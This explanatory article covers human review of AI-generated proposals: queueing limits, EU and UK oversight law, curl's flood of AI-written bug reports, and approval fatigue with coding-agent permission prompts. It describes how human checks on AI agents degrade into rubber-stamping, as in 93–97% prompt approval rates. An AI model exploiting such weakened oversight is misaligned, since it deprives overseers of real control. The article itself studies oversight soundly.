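# Human review of AI-generated proposals: workload, rejection rates and fatigue

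## What a human reviewer of AI proposals is asked to do

In human review of AI-generated proposals, a person approves or rejects each proposal an AI system submits before it takes effect. A proposal might be a code change, a report of a suspected bug, an attempted proof, an image label or a request to run a command on someone's computer. Reviewers include programmers, mathematicians, recruiters, security staff and ordinary users of AI tools.

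Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on human review of AI proposals. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more material than they can check, Naito (2026) observes that deployment guidelines commonly require a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. Such rules depend on reviewers being able to scrutinise everything they receive, but AI systems now produce proposals faster than people can check them.

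### One proposal, from submission to verdict

Many proposals come from AI agents, which are language models that plan a step, carry it out with software tools, observe the result and repeat. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, which govern how much the agent can do independently (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). At a checkpoint, the agent stops and a person decides whether it may proceed.

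Suppose an agent is asked to fix a crash in a payroll program. It edits three files, runs the program's tests and submits the change. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, the agent's written explanation and the test results, and can open the rest of the program if the change makes no sense without it. The reviewer can also ask for another test, a smaller change, a reason for a particular line or a colleague's opinion. A new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new is more useful than another explanation from the agent, because it is evidence about the program. The explanation would be more text from the system under review, which the reviewer would also have to check.

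Naito divides reviewing an item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement a passage is and therefore which standard applies to it. In explaining the payroll fix, the agent might report that all tests passed, which the reviewer can confirm, and add that the crash came from an empty date field, which is an inference the reviewer has to find plausible or not. Judgment means evaluating the passage by that standard. Response is the action that follows, such as writing out the reasons for a refusal. Naito argues that more accurate models tend to reduce only the effort of judgment, and that much of this reduction comes from reviewers checking less once errors become rare.

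The reviewer can then approve the change, reject it, send it back with comments or pass it to someone with more knowledge or authority. The simplest way to count these outcomes is to treat a change sent back for repairs as a rejection and the repaired version as a new proposal.

When the reviewer approves a change, the new lines go into the payroll program. Any error in them stays there until a payslip comes out wrong and somebody traces the cause. After a rejection, the old code remains, and the agent tries something else or the task lapses. If the rejected change was sound, nobody is likely to find out, because nobody runs it.

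Approval has different consequences for other kinds of proposals. When a user approves an agent's request to run a command, the command runs immediately, and any folder it deletes may be impossible to recover. When a security team approves a bug report, a developer still has to reproduce the bug and write a fix, and so can catch a mistaken approval before anything changes. When a mathematician accepts a proof, other people may build on the theorem for years.

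### Four outcomes and five rates

Every proposal is either good or bad, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Each letter in the table is the number of proposals with that outcome, and N is the total.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** | A: correct approval | B: false rejection |
| **Bad proposal** | C: false approval | D: correct rejection |

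Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (A + B) / N | share of submitted proposals that are in fact good |
| Approval rate | (A + C) / N | share of all proposals that the reviewer approves |
| Hit rate | A / (A + B) | share of good proposals that the reviewer approves |
| False approval rate | C / (C + D) | share of bad proposals that the reviewer approves |
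| Precision | A / (A + C) | share of approved proposals that are good |

The rejection rate is one minus the approval rate. Hit rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have correct approvals as the numerator. The hit rate is the share of good proposals that were approved, while precision is the share of approved proposals that were good. A reviewer who approves everything has a hit rate and a false approval rate of 100%, and a precision equal to the base rate.

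The base rate describes the incoming proposals, and the hit rate and false approval rate describe how the reviewer handles them. The approval rate and precision depend on both.

Of the five, only the approval rate can be calculated from a log of verdicts alone. To fill in the four cells, someone must establish whether each proposal was good without relying on the reviewer's decision. How hard that is depends on the field. Software can check the proof of a theorem in formal notation, provided that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Reid and colleagues note that a program can verify much of what software agents produce and that errors there surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Even in software, a change can pass every test and still be one that the maintainers would not want. People therefore have to decide in advance what counts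 as "good", for example that the proof is valid, that the maintainers would merge the change after a full examination, or that the command does what the user wanted without causing harm.

### Three kinds of stream

Base rates differ so much between kinds of work that the word "reviewer" covers rather different jobs.

Nearly all of a coding agent's permission requests, such as to read a file, install a library or run a test, are sensible steps towards the user's goal. A false rejection causes a short delay, because the agent can ask again or find another way, but a false approval of one harmful command among hundreds of harmless ones can erase data or send a password to a stranger. The reviewer is therefore useful almost entirely for catching the rare harmful request.

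Good and bad proposals are both common among code changes by AI agents, and a reviewer can do harm by approving a bad one or rejecting a good one. A false approval puts a defect into a program that other people depend on, and someone has to find it later. A false rejection wastes useful work and the time the reviewer spent reading it, and may leave a known fault in place. Which error is worse depends on the program. A maintainer of payroll software has more reason to worry about false approvals than someone building a prototype that will be discarded in a month.

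Most speculative bug reports and attempted proofs of hard theorems are wrong, because the system that generates them tries many ideas and few hold up. False rejections usually do more harm than false approvals, since they can leave a real security hole open for an attacker to find or discard a correct proof. Falsely approving a bug report wastes a developer's afternoon on a bug that does not exist, which is tolerable once but seriously disruptive if it happens all day. Proofs are a partial exception, because a false approval leaves a false theorem in circulation if no further check follows.

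Whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection does more harm depends largely on what happens after the verdict, not only on the share of good proposals. A mistake does less harm when somebody will check again, as a developer does with an approved bug report, than when the verdict is final, as with an approved command or a discarded proof.

In an invented case that will serve as a running example, an AI system submits 300 proposals a day, of which 30 are good, and one reviewer has six hours to deal with them. Most of the proposals are bad, as in a queue of speculative bug reports. The reviewer does not know which proposals are good or, on an ordinary day, how many are.

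### What the law requires of the reviewer

No general law governs how programmers review an AI agent's code. Legislators have concentrated on systems that affect people's health, safety and rights, and on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. There, the AI's proposal is typically a recommendation about a person, and the rules describe the reviewer's role in some detail.

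Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system (the company that supplies it) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026). Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and bring the system to a safe halt. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output. Researchers usually study a narrower form, in which a person follows a machine's suggestion when the available evidence shows it to be wrong.

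A companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles give the reviewer the power to refuse and require the deployer to choose someone able to use that power.

The two articles are much less detailed about working conditions. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of outputs per person, although a lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. The rule on automation bias covers only awareness, so nobody has to show that reviewers resist the bias. Lawmakers went further for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That requirement does not apply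 in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start date as 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The regulated products include medical devices and machinery.

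Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. A human can therefore review a case before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a remedy.

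The restriction covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it would be empty if any click by any employee counted as human involvement. EU data protection authorities ruled this out in 2017 with guidelines that call for meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". A decision therefore remains solely automated if a person rubber-stamps it, meaning they approve the proposal without examining it. The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which Rijo also describes. A credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Parts of the GDPR may still change. Member states agreed a negotiating position on wider amendments in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next.

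The United Kingdom still tests whether a decision is solely automated, but it has changed the rules that apply to such decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The new text treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the old dispute over what counts as review is now about the meaning of that phrase.

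The most concrete answer to that dispute comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from March 2026 on automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
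- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and organisations to record how the reviewer took part. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. An organisation with too few reviewers may check only a sample, but it must treat the remaining decisions as automated and provide the safeguards that automated decisions require. The guidance was not yet final in November 2026, when *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, still listed the regulator's work on the subject as forthcoming.

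Recruitment shows how easily a process fails this test. Most employers who spoke to the ICO for *Meaningful human involvement* believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores but, with many applications to get through, reads the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. In terms of the two-by-two table, the tool has proposed rejecting the candidate and the manager has approved the proposal without examining it. The same manager may have properly reviewed the green candidates.

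### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made the best-known case against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. The research Green reviewed suggests that people often defer to algorithms or override them when they should not, and have trouble telling good outputs from bad ones, so a legal right to override an algorithm does not give them the ability to judge when to use it.

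Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making weak systems look safe. An agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame when the tool errs. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible in this way without having had meaningful control. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have a say in approving the result.

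The argument for keeping mandates for human review starts with what happens without review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine on the ride-hailing company Uber, which had used software to suspend drivers automatically over suspected fraud or low ratings, and to remove some permanently for persistently low ratings. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. The case shows that a rule requiring review gives a regulator grounds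 to act, but not how many wrongful suspensions a reviewer would have caught, since no one reviewed the decisions.

The table also supports a simple argument for human review. Without it, every bad proposal takes effect, so even a mediocre reviewer who stops a third of them is an improvement, provided that the reviewer does not also stop too many good ones. Green would reply that this is the wrong comparison, because the agency might never have adopted the system without the reassurance of a human check. Who is right depends on what organisations would do if review were not mandatory. A fallible reviewer is better than none if they would deploy the system anyway, but if they would adopt it only with a reviewer, Green's objection holds, and the reviewer's performance becomes part of the case for or against the whole system.

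The newer rules address part of this criticism. Article 26 and the ICO's criteria call for competence, training and authority as well as a human presence, and the ICO considered what the manager had read as well as the manager's click. These requirements cover the reviewer's qualifications and conduct, but neither Article 14 nor the ICO's five criteria require an organisation to measure its reviewers' hit rate or false approval rate. Green wants this kind of evidence before anyone relies on the reviewers.

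## How the volume of proposals sets the time for each decision

A reviewer who divides a six-hour day equally among 300 proposals has 72 seconds for each. In that time the reviewer must open the proposal, work out what it would do, test anything doubtful and record a verdict. If a careful check takes six minutes, the reviewer can finish 60 proposals a day, leaving 240 unreviewed.

A reviewer who picks those 60 at random will see, on average, six of the day's 30 good proposals and leave the other 24 unreviewed. Checking every proposal carefully would take 30 hours of work a day. That would require more than five reviewers, because five would have no spare capacity to keep the queue under control.

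### Why a nearly full queue is a slow one

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the reviewer's workload with three quantities. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of proposals submitted per day. The service rate, μ, is the average number the reviewer can finish per day when another is always waiting. Utilisation is λ divided by μ. When it is below one, it equals the share of working time the reviewer spends reviewing.

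The simplest model has one reviewer who takes proposals in order of arrival. Proposals arrive at random moments, and the time each check takes varies randomly around its average, with many short checks and a few very long ones. If λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from submission to verdict is

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

With a capacity of 60 proposals a day and 50 arrivals, W, the average time from arrival to decision, is one tenth of a working day, or 36 minutes. This consists of 30 minutes of waiting and six minutes for the check. Increasing arrivals by 14%, to 57 a day, more than triples W to a third of a day, or two hours. Multiplying W by the arrival rate gives the average number of proposals waiting or under review.

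| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Mean time to a verdict | Mean number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 36 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 6 hours, a full working day | 59 |
| 60 | 100% | no stable average | grows slowly, without limit |
| 300 | 500% | no stable average | grows by 240 a day |

Proposals have to wait even at 50 arrivals a day because they come in bunches. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot use that time to check proposals that will arrive at two. As arrivals approach capacity, the reviewer has fewer quiet spells in which to clear the last bunch. If every check took exactly six minutes, the average wait before a check would halve, but it would still grow without limit as arrivals approached 60 a day.

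At exactly 60 arrivals a day, the formula divides by zero. The reviewer can keep up on an average day, but busy spells add to the backlog, and any time left idle once a quiet spell has cleared it is lost. In this model, the expected backlog after 250 working days is about 140 proposals and still rising. Above 60 arrivals a day, the surplus accumulates. At 300 a day, the reviewer ends the first five-day week with 1,200 unchecked proposals, which would take 20 working days to check carefully.

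Five reviewers would have a combined capacity of exactly 300, so their backlog would also grow without limit. A sixth reviewer would reduce utilisation to 83%.

Real queues differ from the model because reviewers speed up when they see a long queue, submitters send duplicates when they get no answer, and an automatic scanner may deliver dozens of reports at once. The formula therefore predicts actual waiting times poorly. It is more useful for explaining why a team that coped well last month can fall far behind after a modest rise in submissions.

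### What to do with the other 240

A lone reviewer can work faster, check a sample, postpone the surplus or restrict what comes in.

Reviewers who work faster to get through every proposal spend 72 seconds on each, a fifth of the time a careful check takes.

With sampling, the reviewer checks 60 proposals properly, and somebody has to decide whether to approve or reject the other 240 by default. On average, those 240 contain 24 good proposals and 216 bad ones. Approving them all puts the 216 bad proposals into effect, and rejecting them all discards most of the day's good ones. When the proposals concern people, the default also has legal consequences, because the ICO's draft guidance treats unsampled decisions as automated.

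Postponing decisions works during a temporary surge if quieter weeks follow. If proposals always arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, postponing amounts to rejection, because the reviewer never gets to the ones at the back of the queue. Proposals also become outdated while they wait. A code change written for last month's version of the payroll program may no longer fit this month's.

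Restricting intake lowers the rate at which proposals arrive. Methods include limiting submissions, filtering them, removing rewards and temporarily closing submissions. One well-known software project has tried nearly all of these in less than two years.

### The curl project

Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and its developers estimate it has about thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security hole, and a small team decides whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, regularly publishes figures about these reports.

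In 2019 curl started a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, to pay people who reported genuine ones. The bounty worked well for years, but Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, far below the share in earlier years. About a fifth of submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports generated with AI, and others were bad reports that people could have written without AI.

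Curl was then receiving only about two reports a week, but three or four of the security team's seven members looked at every report. Each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. Only one report in twenty was genuine, so the team spent at least 30 hours on review for every real vulnerability, and several times that if many reports took longer. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

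The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. By then the program had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and the flood of reports stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was unsure whether ending the rewards or moving to GitHub had caused the drop. The team disliked GitHub's reporting tools, which had no labels for slop and no way to publish rejected reports. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

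The reports then came back in larger numbers and were much better. In April Stenberg said the volume was about double the 2025 rate and the share of reports confirmed was 15–16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Nearly all of the reports showed signs of AI use. Removing the bounty had not reduced the volume for long. It may have improved the quality by driving away people who only wanted the money, but AI models were also improving over the same months, and curl's figures don't show which explains the better reports.

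Stenberg reported in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, whose usual 50-hour week already included late nights, now spent almost every day on these reports. Stenberg wrote that unless the team dealt with reports about as fast as they arrived, "the backlog just grows". For the first time, Stenberg's wife expressed concern about these hours.

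Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl team would close its vulnerability report form on 1 July and reopen it on 3 August. The maintainers felt relieved within days of the closure and went back to reviewing features and improving neglected code, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). No emergency occurred, and no paying customer reported a problem. Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited, and expected that many reports, with more duplicates than usual, might be waiting for the form to reopen. A month's closure gives maintainers a rest, but it reduces their total work only if some of the held-back reports are never submitted.

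The volume did not fall in the autumn. On 14 October curl published a release that fixed twenty-two vulnerabilities. The team had brought the release forward because of one serious vulnerability, only the third that curl had rated "high" since 2021. Under rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's AI-based scanner, so a policy of discarding AI-generated reports unread would have excluded it.

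Since 26 October the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, in the hope that outsiders will share the work of assessing and fixing them. Stenberg acknowledged that this does not reduce the work each report requires and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, but that the key maintainers were overloaded and saw no end to the reports. All of the hundreds received in recent months had involved AI to some extent.

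### How better reports made more work

On 5 November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

| Period | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
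|---|---|---|
| 2024 | a quarter to a fifth of the May 2026 rate | roughly 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Scanner batch, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others, because curl had recently raised its standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. The share of good proposals in the batch also depends on what counts as good. Of the 45 reports, 11% were good as vulnerability reports, but 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing. An outside security engineer's AI-assisted review in June had a similar result. Of the 22 issues it produced, curl confirmed one as a vulnerability, and most of the others were bugs or unclear documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

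A maintainer can sometimes reject an obviously invented report after a few lines, but has to read a plausible one carefully even if it turns out to be wrong. The AI-written reports that curl now receives run to hundreds of lines, but they usually include a working demonstration of the problem, which makes the claim easier to test. The demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce.

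A confirmed report also leads to further work. In *The pressure*, Stenberg lists the steps: verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug was introduced, write a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. A false report requires only the first step. Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that few reporters help with the later steps. Of the 41 real problems in the November batch, eleven were still waiting for a fix when he wrote about it.

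In the running example, suppose that every check takes six minutes and that each good proposal needs another 24 minutes of follow-up from the same reviewer. If one proposal in ten is good, the average is 8.4 minutes per proposal, and the reviewer can handle about 43 a day. If half are good, the average rises to 18 minutes, and the reviewer can handle only 20. The reviewer then completes ten good proposals a day instead of about four, but the queue grows faster.

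Something like this seems to have happened at curl. Two reports a week with 5% confirmed comes to about one vulnerability every ten weeks. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 that year, or nearly two a week. Stenberg has not published the hours per report for 2026, so it is impossible to say how much of the extra work came from better reports and how much from more of them. Both added work, and the maintainers could no longer expect most reports to lead to nothing further.

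### Other open-source projects

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published a survey on AI and open-source development in October 2026. The survey covered 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Their proposals are mostly pull requests, code changes that someone asks a project to adopt.

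The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers said contributions had grown since the rise of generative AI, and that they estimated 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output. In large projects, the figures were 69% and 31%. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of maintainers of large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their review cycles. Burnout had replaced code quality as these maintainers' main worry.

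These are impressions from a small sample, and only some of the respondents maintain large projects. Nobody checked whether a quarter of the pull requests really were poor, and maintainers with overflowing queues may remember the worst ones best. The survey is better evidence that maintainers feel overloaded than of how many poor pull requests they receive.

Reviews can take longer even when AI speeds up each check, because submissions can grow faster than the reviewer's capacity. This may explain why respondents who use AI said it cuts their review time by more than 40%, as Zorz reports, while most maintainers of large projects said that reviews take longer. For example, if AI shortens the six-minute check by 40%, the reviewer's capacity rises from 60 to 100 a day. If daily submissions rise from 50 to 97 over the same period, the mean time to a verdict increases from 36 minutes to two hours.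 According to Carter, reviews also take longer because many submissions look clean at first but lack proper testing or do not fit the design of the program.

Extra reviewing capacity may attract more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) studied GitHub projects before and after they adopted Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. Adoption brought a sharp initial rise in submissions and more review work for maintainers. Contributions from people later declined, but the increase in pull requests from bots persisted. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, while bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. Tunc concludes that the tool made the maintenance burden worse overall. A project that adds capacity expecting submissions to stay the same may therefore gain less than it hoped.

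### Whether less time changes the verdict

Curl's maintainers largely protected the time for each report, which meant long days, a month's closure and a more public process. Organisations with fixed hours and fixed deadlines are more likely to cut the time per item. It is hard to find out whether less time changes reviewers' decisions, because those who work quickly often differ from slower ones in experience or in the cases they receive. The clearest evidence comes from patent offices and involves no AI proposals.

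To decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, a US patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications for anything similar. Examiners spend about 19 hours on each application on average. The patent office sets the expected time based on the technology and the examiner's grade, and most promotions cut it by roughly 10–15%. An examiner at the top of the ordinary scale has about half as long as a junior colleague for the same kind of application.

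In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used these promotions to study the effect of time on examiners' decisions. From records of more than a million applications, they compared each examiner's decisions before and after successive promotions. As their time per application shrank, examiners searched less thoroughly, made fewer obviousness rejections and granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner as much time as a junior one would lower the overall grant rate by roughly 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

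Promotion changes more than the time allowance, so the rise in grant rates could have other causes. Promoted examiners have more experience, and may grant more because they have learned to recognise a sound application quickly. Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of experience and found that grant rates rose at the promotions themselves rather than gradually with each year in the job. Senior examiners can also sign decisions without a supervisor's approval, which might make them more lenient. That could explain some of the rise at the higher grades, but grant rates also rose at lower promotions that don't give examiners this authority.

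A higher grant rate could also be an improvement, if examiners with plenty of time had been rejecting too many applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at how the European and Japanese patent offices had treated the same inventions. By this measure, the additional patents were of below-average quality. The comparison is imperfect because foreign offices apply somewhat different law and make their own mistakes, but it suggests that many of the extra grants were false approvals. The examiners had less time for each application, which is a different problem from being tired at the end of a long session.

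Applying the 14 points to AI review would be unwise. Examiners started with many hours and lost about half of them, whereas the reviewer with 300 proposals goes from six minutes to 72 seconds, a cut of 80%. The direction of the effect may also differ. US law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse, so refusing takes more work than granting. The examiner has to find evidence, write out an argument and often deal with the applicant's reply. In a queue where approval requires the reviewer to reproduce a bug and rejection requires one click, lack of time would probably produce more rejections.

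Review time can fall very far when one verdict takes almost no effort, as it did at the US health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by the journalists Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica, describes software that Cigna used to compare treatments with diagnoses. When the two did not match the company's list of acceptable pairs, the software flagged the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. Because the software was proposing a denial, the doctor accepted its proposal by rejecting the patient's claim.

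Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, taking about ten seconds to sign 50.

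Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the check took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care, and that patients and doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal. However, a refused claim can still leave a patient with a bill, and the option to appeal doesn't help patients who don't use it.

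The Cigna figures are weaker evidence than the patent study on whether time changes verdicts, because nobody gave comparable claims to doctors with more time, and many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules. But they are strong evidence that a doctor can sign a decision that no doctor has considered. The doctor's approval added nothing if matching the codes was enough to settle a claim, as Cigna's reply implies, and 1.2 seconds was too short for medical judgement if the claim needed it.

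## What approval and rejection rates reveal about a reviewer

Few organisations have records of how long each review took, as Cigna did for its doctors' claim reviews. Most have only a log of verdicts, from which they can calculate how often a reviewer approves or rejects. That rate depends on the proposals as well as on the reviewer, so it isn't enough to tell whether someone who approves nearly everything is rubber-stamping or whether someone who rejects a lot is careful.

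### One equation with three unknowns

Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false approval rate. In a batch of N proposals, pN are good, and the reviewer approves a share H of them. The other (1 − p)N are bad, and the reviewer approves a share F of those. Adding the two groups of approvals and dividing by N gives

approval rate = p·H + (1 − p)·F.

A log of verdicts gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Many combinations of the three unknowns on the right-hand side produce the same total. Suppose a strong reviewer and a weak one each judge the running example's 300 proposals, of which 30 are good, so p = 0.10.

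| Daily average | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 90% | 45% |
| False approval rate (F) | 5% | 10% |
| Good proposals approved | 27 | 13.5 |
| Bad proposals approved | 13.5 | 27 |
| Approval rate | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Precision | two thirds | one third |

Both reviewers approve an average of 40.5 proposals a day. The weak reviewer rejects more than half of the good proposals and approves twice as many bad ones as the other reviewer, but a manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell them apart. Someone who approved 13.5% of the proposals at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate and a precision of 10%.

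Even when the base rate is known, the approval rate can leave H undetermined. If p is 0.10 and the approval rate is 13.5%, F must lie between 3.9% and 15%, but H can be anything from 0 to 100%. The approval rate mostly reflects how the reviewer handles the common kind of proposal, but the reviewer is often there to catch the rare kind, such as a genuine bug or a dangerous command.

A change in the approval rate over time is just as ambiguous. If the share of good proposals rises from 10% to 30% and the strong reviewer's H and F stay the same, the approval rate rises from 13.5% to 30.5%. A manager might suspect that the reviewer has become careless when only the proposals have changed.

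### What the 93% figure supports

Until August 2026, Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked all users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. It also announced that an automatic classifier would replace most prompts by default on several subscription plans.

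These approval rates are good evidence that the prompts interrupt people many times for each refusal. At 93%, a user answers about 14 prompts for each one refused, and at 97% about 33. The rates alone do not prove rubber-stamping. Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, ten are dangerous, and users approve 930. The 70 refusals could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them, since people also refuse harmless commands when they change their minds or prefer another approach. H must then be between 93% and 94%, but F could be anything from 0 to 100%.

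Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to refuse Claude, which makes it more plausible that they approve permission requests without paying attention. The comparison is not conclusive, because a reasonable plan may still not be what the user wants. Plans probably deserve refusal more often than commands do.

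The published approval rates also leave out actions that users approved in advance. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands, or about everything. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The Decoder, in an article on Anthropic's research, reports that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. The rates also cover a changing mix of people and commands, so the rise from 93% to 97% does not show that individual users became less careful.

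Surveys give more direct evidence about attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved without close review more often than other developers.

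People probably overstate how careful they are, so approving requests without reading them closely is likely common. That doesn't mean most dangerous requests get through, because a reviewer can sensibly approve a request to read a file without much thought and still carefully check a request to delete one.

### What lies behind verdicts on pull requests

Pull requests to open-source projects leave a public record. Maintainers accept a request by merging it, which adds the change to the project. Researchers usually count a request closed without merging as a rejection. Much of their work draws on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub in 2025.

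*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,799 closed pull requests from AIDev that had at least one human comment. Five agents wrote the requests: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Maintainers merged 63% of them. The researchers read 353 of the rejected requests and 364 of the merged ones by hand.

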